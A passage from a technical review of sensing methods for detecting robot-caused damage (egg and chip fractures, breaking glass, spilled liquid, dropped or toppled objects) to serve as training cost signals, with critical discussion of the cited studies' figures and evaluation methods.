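A cost signal that adds up fracture windows would also count the same damage several times. Eggshells crack progressively, so the 54 eggs produced 216 fracture windows, or four per egg. The chips averaged 2.2 windows each. Counting at most one fracture per grasp would fix this, and the detector would then need to catch only one of the four windows to register a broken egg. But a single window misclassified as a fracture would then be enough to mark a harmless grasp as damaging.

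The classifier confused slip with fracture only three times. Some of this success may come from how the researchers collected the data. The arm was moving in every slip recording and still in every fracture recording, and the motor current followed a different pattern in each. With motor readings alone, the classifier still reached an F1 score of 0.582 for fracture. It reached 0.809 with sound from the films alone and 0.851 with the full system, so it clearly relies mostly on sound to detect fracture. The outer film helped with slip but made little difference for fracture, so a detector meant only for breakage could probably do without it.

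### Grasping trials and untested materials

The researchers also used the detector to control the gripper. The robot closed gently on an object and tried a small lift. If the object slipped, the robot put it back and gripped again with 20% more current. If the detector detected a fracture during regripping, the trial ended. With familiar object types, the robot lifted and moved the object without visible slipping or damage in 42 of 46 trials (91.3%). A fixed weak grip succeeded in 71.7% of trials and a fixed strong grip in 60.9%. With three new object types (onion-ring snacks, a plastic cup and a glass beaker coated in soap), the detector-controlled gripper succeeded in 42 of 51 trials (82.4%).

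These are good results for grasping, but they are little evidence of how well the system detects fractures. The weak grip did exactly as well as the controlled one on both fragile foods, with all ten eggs and seven of eight chips intact, so starting gently may explain all of that success. Successful trials also contain no fractures to detect. Once the object was in the air, a report of fracture only made the robot loosen its grip slightly, so false alarms could easily have gone unnoticed.

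The glass beaker was used to test slipping on a new material and was never broken. All the scored fractures came from eggshells and potato chips held between the fingers, a few centimetres from the films. Holding out one egg at a time still leaves 53 other eggs in the training data. The published figures therefore don't measure how well the detector would work on a wineglass that cracks in the grip, a plate that chips against the sink, or a jar that lands on the floor. Testing that would require deliberately breaking many glasses and plates.

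### Breaking glass in a noisy room

For glass that breaks at a distance from the gripper, the best evidence comes from research on security systems and hearing devices. In *An Analysis of Untrained Deep Reservoir Networks for Audio Surveillance*, Baccheschi and Dazzi (2026) tested a network on 5,400 sounds, divided equally among breaking glass, gunshots and screams. It recognized 92.9% of them when the sound had about three times the power of the background noise, and 99.9% when it had at least 100 times the power. These figures pool the three types of sound and exclude false alarms, although the test recordings contained almost seven hours of background noise in which false alarms could have been counted.

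Oh, Itani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Soundscape Control for Augmented Hearing*, give separate scores for breaking glass, and their F1 scores do count false alarms. They were building headphones that let the wearer turn individual sounds up or down, for which they trained a model to detect 20 kinds of sound in five-second clips. Some of the scores were:

| Sound | Alone | With one other sound | With four other sounds |
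|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm clock | 0.991 | 0.985 | 0.969 |
| Breaking glass | 0.927 | 0.791 | 0.736 |
| Door knock | 0.845 | 0.730 | 0.728 |
| Hammer | 0.773 | 0.652 | 0.699 |

The model recognized breaking glass well when it was the only sound in a clip, but as clips contained more sounds, its performance fell more for breaking glass than for any of the other 19 sounds. It tended to confuse breaking glass with knocks, hammering and gunshots, which are all short broadband bursts. A kitchen robot will often make sounds like knocks and hammering when it sets pans on a stove or closes cupboard doors.

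With five sounds at once, lengthening the clips from two seconds to ten raised the average F1 over all 20 kinds of sound from 0.747 to 0.874. A detector that works on finished recordings can use the longer clips, although its estimate of when the glass broke is then less precise.

Thuds are harder to assess because neither test includes them as a category. Door knocks and hammering are probably the nearest substitutes, and their scores are lower than the score for glass when each sound occurs alone.

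Researchers also created much of this test data by mixing separate recordings. *DNN and CNN with Weighted and Multi-task Loss Functions* (2017) reports an average F1 of 90.0% for breaking glass, gunshots and crying babies on data from a public challenge. The organizers inserted these sounds into background recordings because, as *Adaptive Multi-scale Detection of Acoustic Events* (2019) explains, rare sounds are difficult to collect in real life. Mixing allows exact control of the noise level, but the resulting recordings don't include the motor noise of a robot arm a metre from the microphone.

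Another option is a general-purpose model that accepts audio, which a user can ask to identify a sound. *Can Foundation Models Hear What Made That Sound?* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee et al., 2026) compared eleven systems on 23 kinds of household sound, including knocks and running water but not breaking glass. The best of the four Gemini models, which have since been superseded, scored slightly below two specialized audio models at naming the broad type of sound. Depending on the model, 92% to 100% of wrong answers were worded confidently, so a threshold based on how confident the wording is would filter out very few mistakes. The models also couldn't judge distance. They placed most recordings of distant running water close to the microphone, so they may also fail to distinguish a crash at the robot's feet from one in the next room.

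### The labels behind the sound models

Many of these models learned from AudioSet, a collection of more than two million ten-second clips from the internet, with labels from a list of 527 kinds of sound. Each label covers a whole clip and doesn't show when the sound occurred. Many labels are also wrong, which *Weakly Labelled AudioSet Tagging with Attention Neural Networks* (2019) attributes to easily confused categories, human mistakes and faint sounds. The paper also reports that when AudioSet's creators checked the labels, experts examined only ten clips for most categories. They found only 40% of the "harpsichord" labels correct.

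Missing labels are a particular problem for rare events. *PSLA* (2021) found that many clips have a general label without the specific one that also applies, or the reverse. For example, a clip of a glass shattering might be labelled "glass" but not "shatter", and a model trained on it learns to treat shattering as something else. Errors in the test data can also lower a good model's score. *AudioSet-R* (2025) traces one apparent drop in performance to inconsistent labels, which caused correct answers to be marked wrong, and reports consistent improvements after relabelling.

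Paying people to relabel clips can still leave errors. After online workers had checked the labels for *VGGSounder* (2025), a collection of labelled videos, a program flagged 3,616 videos, many with incorrect labels, for volunteers to correct. The collection records separately whether each thing can be heard and whether it can be seen. This matters for robots because a video of a plate smashing under loud music can help train a detector that uses images but would mislead one that uses sound.

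Another approach is to use AudioSet's recordings without their labels. Mejia and colleagues started from a network that had learned to match the dataset's sounds with the accompanying video. They trained robot policies that used a camera and contact microphones, with 40 to 60 demonstrations per task. In a task where the robot flipped a bagel with a spatula, the policy succeeded in 50% of attempts, compared with 15.4% when the sound part of the network was trained from scratch. This suggests that internet audio can help even with vibrations from a gripper, which sound quite different. However, none of the tasks involved detecting breakage, and a damage detector would still need some labelled examples of breakage.

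### Setting down a glass while somebody knocks

Maldonado, Bozcuoğlu and Zetzsche (2020), in *Multimodal Contact Detection using Auditory and Force Features for Reliable Object Placing*, tested a detector against deliberate distractions. A household robot lowered a glass onto a table 60 times, and the detector had to recognize the moment of contact from a microphone in the robot's head and a force sensor in its wrist. A researcher knocked on the table at random moments in 20 trials and hit the robot's hand in another 20.

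Both kinds of knock produced peaks in the sound signal. The force readings were also ambiguous, because they looked much the same when the glass touched down as when the arm started to rise again. Using both signals, the detector reached a precision of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.97 for contact. The detector's most informative feature was the loudness of the sound.

The study also reports an average accuracy of 99.94%, but only 146 of the 81,514 test samples were contacts, so never reporting contact would have scored 99.82%. The researchers split the data by sample rather than by trial, so samples a few milliseconds apart from the same touchdown could appear in both the training and test sets. Precision and sensitivity may well be lower on a new trial. The researchers didn't test sound alone, so the study doesn't show how many of the knocks would have been mistaken for contact without the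 force sensor. But the results support using sound and force together when a robot has to tell its own impacts from those caused by people.

### A thud in another room

A sound model can correctly classify a thud without identifying what fell. *HomeEmergency* (Mullen, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for a home robot that listens for people falling over. Whisper-AT, a sound model with AudioSet's 527 labels, classifies overlapping four-second stretches of audio. If the top label is on a list that includes "thud" and "thunk", the robot looks for the source. In half of the test episodes, the thud came from a fallen object such as a box or a suitcase.

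To check whether there is an emergency, the robot sends camera images to a vision-language model. In simulated falls, the whole system missed 20% of emergencies and raised a false alarm in 3% of the other episodes. Most misses occurred because the robot didn't reach the right place in time, so these rates don't measure how well Whisper-AT recognizes thuds.

Neither the simulated homes nor the four real apartments had much background noise. Mullen and colleagues warn that noise could drown out the thud, or that building work could send the robot on many pointless searches. In robot training, noise from building work would produce false cost signals, at least if the system penalized every thud without checking the camera.

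### Wrong culprits and silent damage

Even a perfect sound detector often could not identify which object broke. *MicCheck* could distinguish a glass cup from a steel tumbler when the microphone was touching the object, but the sound of a crash from a shelf of six identical glasses doesn't show which one broke. This may not matter if the cost signal is the same for every breakage, but it does if the signal is supposed to depend on the object. For example, cracking an egg for a recipe that calls for one is no loss.

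A more serious problem is that the robot may not have caused the sound. If somebody drops a plate while the robot is wiping a table, the detector will correctly register breakage from a room microphone, and the algorithm will penalize the robot for wiping. A contact sensor makes this less likely because it mostly registers what the gripper touches, but it will miss some things that the robot breaks with its elbow. An engineer could compare the time of the crash with the robot's recorded movements and forces, as in the glass-placing trials. Without a camera, it would still be difficult to tell whether the robot was responsible if a glass rolled for three seconds before falling.

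Some damage makes hardly any noise. *Crackling noise in three-point bending of heterogeneous materials* (2011) notes that ductile materials, which deform before they break, produce fewer large bursts of sound than brittle ones. A robot can bend a fork, crush a loaf of bread or squash a raspberry almost silently. The *SAFE* detector has not yet been tested on such materials. Water that runs slowly across a counter into a laptop also makes very little sound.

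## Detecting spilled liquid in camera images

A camera can record a spill that makes no noise and never touches the gripper. In simulation, Balaji and colleagues could count the water particles that reached a laptop. In a real kitchen, a program has to find the water in an image and then decide whether it is out of place, since most of the liquid there is where it belongs.

### Why liquid is hard to see

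Clear water is hard to see in camera images. Narasimhan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Self-supervised Transparent Liquid Segmentation for Robotic Pouring*, point out that a perfectly transparent liquid is visible only because it bends the light passing through it. Depth cameras that project infrared light don't solve the problem, because water bends that light too. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Segment Liquids in Real-world Images*, add that the same liquid can look transparent, mirror-like or opaque depending on the lighting and the viewing angle. Liquid also has no fixed shape, so a network can't learn a typical outline as it can for a cup.

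An obvious approach is background subtraction, which means photographing the dry scene and then looking for pixels that have changed. Narasimhan and colleagues found that this works well for coloured water in a cup but fails for clear water. Clear water changes the pixels too little to exceed the threshold, and a lower threshold lets in noise. A thin film on a table is probably even harder to detect, since it contains less water to bend the light and may cover only a tiny part of the image.

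### From a liquid mask to a cost

Segmentation means deciding, for each pixel, whether it shows liquid. The result is a mask, which gives the location of the liquid but not whether it belongs there. That takes a separate rule, for example that liquid may be in a cup, a bowl or the sink and is a spill anywhere else. The cost is then

$$c = a \times |L \setminus (K \cup B)|$$

where $L$ is the set of pixels that show liquid after the pour, $K$ is the set that containers cover, and $B$ is the set that already showed liquid before the robot started. The formula counts the pixels in $L$ that are in neither $K$ nor $B$, and multiplies by $a$, the area of table that one pixel covers.

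Suppose each pixel in an overhead camera's image covers 2 by 2 millimetres. The robot fills a cup 8 centimetres wide, but 3 millilitres of water miss the cup and spread out 1 millimetre deep. The liquid mask has 2,000 pixels, with 1,250 inside the cup's outline and 750 on the table. If the table was dry beforehand, the cost is 750 × 4 = 3,000 square millimetres, or 30 square centimetres. If 200 of the 750 pixels were already wet, the cost is 22 square centimetres.

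Small errors matter because the spill covers only 0.24% of the image. A detector that wrongly marks 0.25% of the pixels outside the cup would report a spill of about the same size on a dry table. Ignoring isolated specks would remove some of these errors, but not those caused by a large reflection. The container mask must also be accurate. If it is two pixels too small all the way round, the outer ring of water in a full cup counts as a spill of about 10 square centimetres. An engineer could enlarge the mask slightly, but the detector would then miss drips at the foot of the cup.

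The rule works best after the pour is over, because during the pour it would count the stream in mid-air as spilled. Some pouring systems already wait until then to measure the liquid. *Uncertainty-aware Planning with Inaccurate Models for Robotized Liquid Handling* (2025) assumes the robot can measure the liquid level only after each pouring action, which is typical when the camera is on the robot's hand.

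The cup or the arm may also block a single camera's view. *OpenRUA* (2026) describes a robot agent that wrote its own program for wiping up a spill, using three cameras and a rule close to the one above. The program marks the spill by colour in each image and projects the three masks onto the plane of the table. It keeps a connected region only if at least 90% of its projected points are on the table, and then keeps only the 5-millimetre squares where all three masks agree. Requiring agreement should remove many reflections, because they appear in different places from different angles. But if each camera independently missed 10% of the wet squares, the combined mask would miss 27% of them. A detector meant to catch every spill might do better to require only two cameras to agree.

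A spill's area is only a rough guide to its volume. *DropleX* (2025), which uses a tablet's touchscreen to sense liquids, notes that alcohol spreads over a larger area than the same volume of water.

### Heated water and a thermal camera

To train a segmentation network, researchers need images with the liquid pixels marked. Drawing these masks by hand is slow, so several research groups have looked for ways to avoid it.

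In *Visual Closed-Loop Control for Pouring Liquids*, Schenck and Fox (2016) used a thermal camera and a colour camera, side by side, to film a robot pouring water heated to about 93°C. The water was much hotter than its surroundings, so a temperature threshold could produce a mask of the liquid. To transfer the mask to the colour image, they aligned the two cameras using a paper checkerboard. A bright lamp warmed the black squares more than the white ones, so the pattern appeared in both images.

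The network then learned to predict the thermal masks from colour images alone. A second network estimated the volume in the container from the predicted masks, and a simple controller used that estimate to tilt the cup. In 30 pours of 100 to 300 millilitres into two mugs and a bowl, the average error was 38 millilitres. Schenck and Fox considered this good enough for most household pouring but warned that the detection network would not generalize to other tasks or environments.

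A liquid detector can perform much worse on containers that were not in its training data. In *Perceiving and Reasoning About Liquids Using Fully Convolutional Networks*, Schenck and Fox (2017) trained a network on 1,009 pours and tested it on 20 pours into new containers. The score combines precision and sensitivity over all possible thresholds, and a perfect detector would get 100%. With colour images, the network scored 95.1% on its training data but only 23.7% on the new containers. The best version scored 49.4% on the new containers, using greyscale images and optical flow, which measures how each part of the image moves between frames. Optical flow helps detect a falling stream but is much less useful for a puddle that has stopped spreading.

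Because so few pixels show liquid, the networks Schenck and Fox trained directly on full pouring sequences learned to label every pixel as dry. They solved this by training first on cropped images with plenty of liquid and by giving errors on dry pixels a tenth of the weight of errors on liquid pixels. The problem would be worse for a spill detector, because most episodes contain no spilled liquid.

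### Green water turned clear

Heating water and cooling the cups between trials is tedious, so Narasimhan and colleagues used dye instead. They recorded 15 videos of pours with green water and 15 with clear water. They used background subtraction to make a mask of the water in each green-water image. They then trained an image-translation network to make the green water look clear without moving anything in the image, so the masks still fitted. They trained a segmentation network on the translated images and their masks.

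They tested the translation method on 133 real images of clear water, which they had labelled by hand. The usual score is overlap, the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true mask divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.72, but it fell to 0.56 when the cup contained little water. This is a bad sign for thin films, although errors at the edge always lower the overlap more on small regions, where they make up more of the total. A network trained on 220 hand-labelled images did somewhat better, at 0.79, so the main benefit of the translation method is saving work.

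In 80 pours with clear water, the robot missed the target level by an average of 0.94% of the cup's height. With green water and background subtraction, the average error was 3.38%, even though the mask from background subtraction was more accurate. That mask included splashes, which made the cup appear fuller than it was, so the robot stopped pouring too early. The clear-water network detected fewer splashes, which made it better at stopping the pour but would be a fault in a spill detector.

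### One label per image

Lin, Fu and Xue (2023), in *PourIt!*, trained without masks. Each of their 3,354 training images had a single label for whether liquid was flowing. They collected both kinds of image by having a robot or a person make the same pouring movement with a full container and with an empty one, and by filming taps that were on or off.

A network trained to distinguish images with a stream of liquid from images without one has to rely on the pixels that differ, mostly those of the stream. A class activation map is a standard way to show how much each part of the image contributed to the network's classification, and applying a threshold turns the map into a mask. Such maps often cover only the most distinctive part of an object. Lin and colleagues therefore added a training term that makes the network's features for liquid regions more similar to each other and less similar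 to those of the background.

The average overlap was 65.9% in familiar scenes and 63.6% in new scenes with different containers and liquids. This small drop is encouraging after the steep one in the 2017 study, though the two studies' scores are not directly comparable. On a real robot, the system poured without spilling in 14 of 15 attempts when the receiving container stood still, and in 9 of 15 when a person moved it randomly.

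### Why a pouring network may ignore a puddle

These three methods were built for pouring, where the liquid that matters is in the cup or the stream. In the 2017 study, the robot sometimes missed the container, and a towel on the table soaked up the water. Schenck and Fox removed this water from the labels because a wet towel looks different from standing water. That was reasonable for pouring, but the network therefore learned to treat spilled water as background.

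Narasimhan and colleagues cropped each image to the area around the cup and then kept only the largest connected region of water. Lin and colleagues trained their network to find flowing liquid, so it may miss puddles, which have usually stopped flowing. With any of these masks, the cost in the rule above could stay at zero while water covered the table.

The pouring results don't measure spills, because a robot can pour 38 millilitres too much into a large mug without spilling any, or pour exactly the right amount into the mug and still splash some over the side.

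A researcher could still use these labelling methods for spills, either by pouring warm or dyed water directly onto a table or by photographing the same table wet and dry and giving each image a single label. The detector would then learn from the kind of liquid it has to find. A thin layer of warm water would cool quickly, so the thermal mask would have to come from the first moments after the spill.

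### Newer datasets and spills on floors

Li and colleagues returned to labelling by hand, producing a dataset of 5,000 real photographs with a mask for each of 14 kinds of liquid. Their best network reached an average overlap of 59.3%. SAM3, a general segmentation model that takes a written prompt, reached 16% without training on these images. These scores probably understate how well the models separate wet from dry, because mistaking tea for coffee counts as an error. But most of the pictures show drinks in cups, bottles and glasses, and many of the water pixels come from ponds and pools. *Phys-Liquid* (2025) is a dataset for estimating the shape and volume of transparent liquids, which is also a different problem from finding a puddle.

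In *Detecting spills using thermal imaging, pretrained deep learning models*, Yeghiyan, Azar and colleagues (2025) used a robot with a thermal and a colour camera to take 4,000 images of floors in two rooms, half of them showing real spills of water, cola or juice. A network that classified whole images as spill or no spill was right on all of the thermal test images and 98.84% of the colour ones. These figures are probably optimistic, since the training and test images came from the same two rooms and may show the same puddles. A version that used both kinds of image side by side also scored 100% on the test set, but its accuracy fell to 60% in a live trial.

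Thermal images also stop showing a spill once the liquid reaches the temperature of the floor, and Yeghiyan and colleagues note that thin films do so soonest. They kept heat sources out of their images, which would be difficult near a stove.

Baranwal, Voelker and colleagues (2025), in *SynSpill*, dealt with the shortage of spill photographs by generating them. An image generator produced 2,000 factory scenes, a person marked where a leak would be plausible, such as under a valve, and the generator painted a spill there. The marked box then served as the label. They used these images, along with some public photographs, to fine-tune Qwen2.5-VL, a VLM. A spill counted as found if the predicted box overlapped the true one by at least half:

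| | Public photographs | Real factory images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL without fine-tuning | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL with fine-tuning | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| RF-DETR, an ordinary object detector, trained on the same data | 0.83 | 0.67 |

The training data mattered more than the type of model. Newer VLMs may need less help, since this one dates from early 2025. A box is a crude measure of a spill's area, and the results don't include a false-alarm rate for clean floors. Many of the spills were oil, which is usually easier to see than water.

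A VLM could instead compare the liquid in the containers before and after, but transparent liquid makes this difficult too. In *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (2026), models tended to match liquid levels between still images instead of tracking what happened to the liquid. One answer described a glass as "empty with just clear liquid at the bottom," and a model that makes this mistake is unlikely to notice that a spoonful is missing.

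Table-cleaning robots offer examples closer to a kitchen spill. The robot in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) finds a soy-sauce stain by comparing the table with an image of it clean. After wiping, it checks again with its wrist camera at 1-millimetre resolution, which reveals thin streaks that the more distant cameras miss. *Push-Wiper* (2026) scores cleaning by the percentage reduction in stain pixels, and a spill cost could use the increase instead. But soy sauce is dark, and neither method would necessarily work on clear water.

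### Scales, wetness sensors and dye

For some training tasks, a kitchen scale may work better than any camera. If a jug loses 203 grams and the cup gains 200, 3 grams went somewhere else. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*FlowVLA*, 2026) placed a scale with a stated accuracy of 0.1 grams under the receiving vessel and used it to provide training labels and check the results. The trained robot poured without using the scale and missed its target by 13.1 grams on average. In their earlier work, Schenck and Fox found scale readings often arrived one or two seconds late, which is a problem for controlling a pour but not for calculating a cost afterwards.

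The force sensor in a robot's wrist is a much less accurate substitute during a pour. When Yang and colleagues used a calibrated wrist reading to decide when to stop pouring, the average error was 19.9 grams, because arm movement and sloshing also change the force. Weighing the jug before and after the pour, with the arm still, should avoid much of this error. Even an exact weight wouldn't show whether the missing 3 grams landed on the counter or in a laptop, or whether the robot knocked over a vase, unless the vase was on a scale too.

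A surface that senses wetness can locate spilled liquid directly. The touchscreen in *DropleX* registers liquid as a fall in capacitance, and the program marks any point whose reading is more than two standard deviations below the average. If the readings from a dry screen followed a normal distribution, about 2% of points would cross that threshold by chance, so a spill detector should require several neighbouring points to cross it together. Such a sensor could replace the laptop in a training set-up, but it detects only water that lands on it.

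Dyeing the water may be the cheapest option. A detector used only to provide a training cost doesn't need to recognize clear water, so a robot could practise with green water while a simple colour threshold detects spills. However, the policy's cameras would also record the green water, and the policy might learn to rely on the colour and spill more when the water is clear. It would therefore need a final test with ordinary water, using a scale to measure spills.

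## Detecting drops and toppled objects in video

A dropped box or a toppled glass is much easier to see than clear water, and it usually stays where it fell. If a program tracks the object's position in each image, a simple rule can detect a drop without training examples. Without such tracking, the detector has to be a trained classifier or a general vision-language model, and most of these detect whether the robot completed its task, which is slightly different from whether it dropped or toppled something.

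### An object that leaves its region

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-HOI*, trained a humanoid robot to carry boxes and gave it a rule for noticing that it had dropped one. A camera on the robot films the box, and a program estimates the box's position and orientation about 40 times a second. The allowed region is a block of space in front of the robot, 0.4 metres long, 0.2 metres wide and 0.4 metres high. The robot's planner also sets a contact signal $c$, which is 1 while the robot is supposed to be holding the box and 0 otherwise. The program reports a drop at frame $t$ if

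$$c_k = 1 \;\text{ and }\; p_k \notin R \quad \text{for } k = t-9, \dots, t$$

where $p_k$ is the position of the box in frame $k$ and $R$ is the allowed region. Because the box has to be outside for ten frames in a row, one bad position estimate can't cause a false alarm.

A box that falls freely from the centre of the region takes about 0.2 seconds to leave it through the bottom, and ten frames take another quarter of a second. By then the box has fallen about a metre and has probably hit the floor, so it is too late to catch it but soon enough to assign a training cost.

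The contact signal prevents the rule from treating every box that the robot sets down as a drop. But it also turns the rule off once the robot is supposed to have let go, so if the robot releases a cup half over the edge of the counter and the cup falls a moment later, the program reports nothing. A detector run on finished recordings could catch such falls by checking where the object is a few seconds after the release.

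The same tracking could detect toppled objects, since it estimates orientation as well as position. For example, a glass might count as toppled when its axis leans more than 45 degrees from vertical for ten frames while nothing is holding it.

The real robot succeeded in 21 of 28 grasps at medium speed, in a series where people deliberately knocked the box away several times. The alarm therefore works at least some of the time, but Lin and colleagues measured how well the robot recovered and did not count the rule's missed drops or false alarms.

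### Drops counted by motion capture

In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) counted drops far more precisely. Their robot hand had to move a knife, a wineglass, a lightbulb and a rubber duck into 4,800 target poses, which took 13.3 hours. Eight cameras tracked 10 to 12 markers on each object. They counted a drop when the object was more than 25 centimetres from the hand for three control steps in a row (0.15 seconds). All the targets were within about 20 centimetres of the hand, so an object still in the hand should not cross that threshold.

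In simulation the limit was 30 centimetres. The researchers lowered it for the real hand because the table was sometimes less than 30 centimetres below the hand, so an object dropped onto it would have counted as held. A robot working 10 centimetres above a counter would need a different kind of rule.

The researchers tested two policies. One received the object's pose from motion capture, and the other had only depth images from a camera on the wrist. Each ran with and without a safety filter, a second network that adjusts the hand's movements to keep hold of the object. Each entry in the table is the number of drops in 300 attempts:

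| Object | Motion capture | Motion capture + filter | Wrist camera | Wrist camera + filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightbulb | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Rubber duck | 7 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Knife | 4 | 1 | 22 | 4 |
| Wineglass | 3 | 1 | 51 | 40 |
| Total (1,200 attempts) | 16 | 4 | 88 | 46 |

The wineglass fell 95 times, which was affordable because it was made of plastic.

These counts show roughly how accurate a camera-based detector would have to be. With motion capture, the filter cut drops by 75%, from 16 to 4. A detector that caught every drop but also raised a false alarm in 1% of the harmless attempts would have reported about 28 drops without the filter and 16 with it, a reduction of only 43%. Three quarters of the reports with the filter would have been false.

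### When the object is hidden or out of the picture

Motion capture is impractical in a kitchen because every object needs markers and must stay inside a ring of cameras. Even in the laboratory, the researchers had to paint parts of the lightbulb black because its reflections looked like markers. When they took the hand out of the ring of cameras, they scored the trials by eye.

An ordinary camera loses track of an object when fingers or an arm block the view. Chuang and colleagues compared the wrist-camera network's estimates of an object's pose with motion capture. The median position error for the wineglass was 16.5 millimetres, which is small compared with a 25-centimetre limit. But the orientation was wrong by more than 45 degrees in 21% of the time steps for the wineglass and 22% for the knife. With errors that large, a rule that uses tilt to detect toppled objects would be useless.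 The estimates came from a small addition to a network trained mainly to move the hand, so a dedicated tracker for a glass on a table should do much better.

A program also needs a rule for frames in which it can't find the object. If it keeps using the last known position, it will miss a drop that happens behind the robot's arm. If it treats a missing object as outside the region, it will raise a false alarm whenever the arm blocks the view for long enough. The safest option is probably to record these frames as unknown and wait until the object reappears.

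A fallen object often leaves the camera's view. When the box in *Pro-HOI* falls, a physics simulator predicts where it will come to rest from its last known pose and its average speed over the last three frames. The robot then turns to look there. In test drops, this enlarged the area in which the robot could find the object again, especially close to its own body. If the detector were used as a training cost, finding the box on the floor would also confirm that it had detected a real drop.

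Tracking also requires a 3D model of each object. Lin and colleagues made theirs by scanning the box with a phone. This is easy for one box but tedious for a whole kitchen, and the program may not detect the fall of a vase that nobody has scanned.

The robot's joint readings are a poor substitute for seeing the object. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, tested classifiers on simulated episodes that the robot's own check had recorded as successes, although many had failed. In one task, inserting a peg into a socket, a classifier that used only joint speeds caught 65% of the failures and wrongly flagged 19% of the real successes. Another classifier, which used only the object's horizontal position, vertical position and area in pixels from the final image, caught 94% and wrongly flagged 1%.

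In a second task, where one arm passed a cube to the other, joint speeds alone revealed 97% of the failures. However, the speeds differed by only about one part in a thousand, and Bedi expects sensor noise on a real robot to hide that difference.

A policy's own behaviour isn't reliable evidence of whether it has dropped an object either. Li, Li and colleagues (*ReViP*, 2026) made a robot close its gripper too early beside a cup, so that its joint readings suggested a successful grasp. In 46 of 50 trials, the policy carried on to the destination with an empty gripper. A robot that completes all its movements may therefore have dropped the object long before.

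### Combining colour, depth and sound

A classifier trained on whole recordings needs neither markers nor 3D models. For *FINO-Net* (2020), Inceoglu, Aksoy and colleagues built a dataset called FAILURE by recording 229 attempts by a two-armed robot to push, place, stack and pour things on a table. The robot had a colour and depth camera on its head and a microphone on its torso. They labelled 147 attempts as failures because the robot had dropped something, hit another object, knocked down a structure, spilled what it was pouring or misjudged where an object was. An attempt that left an object slightly out of place still counted as a success.

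The network processes a recording as follows:

1. A program discards the images in which the arm blocks the view, and splits the rest into approach, manipulation and retreat.
2. It picks four images at random from the approach and four from the retreat. The network therefore compares the table before and after, and receives no images of the manipulation itself.
3. It adds the depth image to the colour image as a fourth channel, so each pixel has three numbers for colour and one for distance. This is early fusion, because it combines the raw data.
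4. Layers that detect visual patterns and retain information from one image to the next process the eight images in order.
5. A separate, smaller network processes the sound, which the program has cut into windows of 32 milliseconds and summarized with 20 numbers per window.
6. The last layers combine the results from images and sound and classify the attempt as a success or a failure. This is late fusion, because each kind of data has already gone through its own network.

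With all three kinds of data, the network classified 98.6% of the test recordings correctly, but the test set contained only about 70 recordings, so this means it made a single error. The researchers also had no separate validation set, and they reported the highest score after early stopping, which means they stopped training when the results looked best. If they used the test recordings to decide when to stop, the score is too high.

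Inceoglu, Aksoy and Sariel (2023), in *Multimodal Detection and Identification of Robot Manipulation Failures*, enlarged the dataset to 324 recordings and used a separate validation set to choose the final network. The scores were lower for every combination of sensors:

| Data used | F1 for detecting failure, 2020 | F1 for detecting failure, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Depth | 0.84 | 0.68 |
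| Sound | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Colour and depth | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Colour, depth and sound | 0.99 | 0.87 |

The stricter test probably explains part of the fall in score, though the new recordings may also have been harder. The 2020 network also started from weights trained on internet photographs, while the 2023 network started from random ones. Even the F1 of 0.87 may be slightly high, since the average was 0.81 when the researchers repeated the test with 50 different random choices of images for each recording.

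Sound improved the results in both years. Inceoglu and colleagues explain that a falling object changes the sound abruptly, whereas eight still images may not show the fall clearly. But harmless sounds, such as dry pasta being poured into a pan without spilling, could also mislead the network.

In one demonstration, the robot succeeded at pouring and at putting a container away, then failed at pushing an object. The version that used only images classified all three attempts correctly. The version with sound classified the second attempt as a failure because the container had knocked against another one.

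The 2023 network also classified the type of failure, with an F1 of 0.80. The dataset has 77 collisions, 28 overturned objects, 25 overflows, 22 misses (where the robot failed to grasp the object) and 20 spills. It has no separate category for drops, and 23 of the 28 overturned objects fell over while the robot was pushing them, so the network had few examples of objects toppling in other ways. The network tended to confuse overflows with spills and collisions with overturned objects, since the table looks similar afterwards. For a cost signal, confusing overflows with spills hardly matters because the food is on the table either way, but confusing collisions with overturned objects matters more because a collision may leave everything upright.

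### Vision-language models as judges

A researcher can give a vision-language model the instruction and the recording and ask whether the task succeeded, without training the model on that particular robot. Some research groups already use the answers as rewards. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how often such answers are right, using 2,197 attempts with their original labels from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated. Of these attempts, 1,176 were failures, and about three quarters of the failures happened naturally rather than being staged or created by editing the recording.

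They tested 13 models. Six were general-purpose, two had been trained for robot work in general, and five were specialists in detecting robot failures. The main score is balanced accuracy, averaged over 13 of the sources, because the other source contains only failures. Here are the results for the four best general models and the five specialists:

| Model | Type | Mean balanced accuracy | Assembly tasks |
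|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | General | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Guardian | Specialist | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | Specialist | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| ViFailback-8B | Specialist | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Specialist | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Specialist | 0.50 | 0.49 |

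Even the best model was wrong about a quarter of the time, and two of the specialists were no better than guessing.

### Why the specialists did worse

Each specialist is a general model that its developers trained further on robot failures. When Navasardyan and colleagues ran the original models on the same recordings, all five did better than the specialists made from them. For example, RoboReward scored 0.619 and its base model 0.675. Guardian almost tied with its base model, at 0.627 against 0.629, but only because two of the sources came from Guardian's own developers. On the other 11 sources, Guardian scored 0.596 and its base model 0.639.

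RoboFAC shows how a weak detector can have a good published score. The paper reports an accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of its test recordings were failures. On a balanced set of 60 recordings from the same source, the model labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures. As a cost signal, it would penalize nearly every episode.

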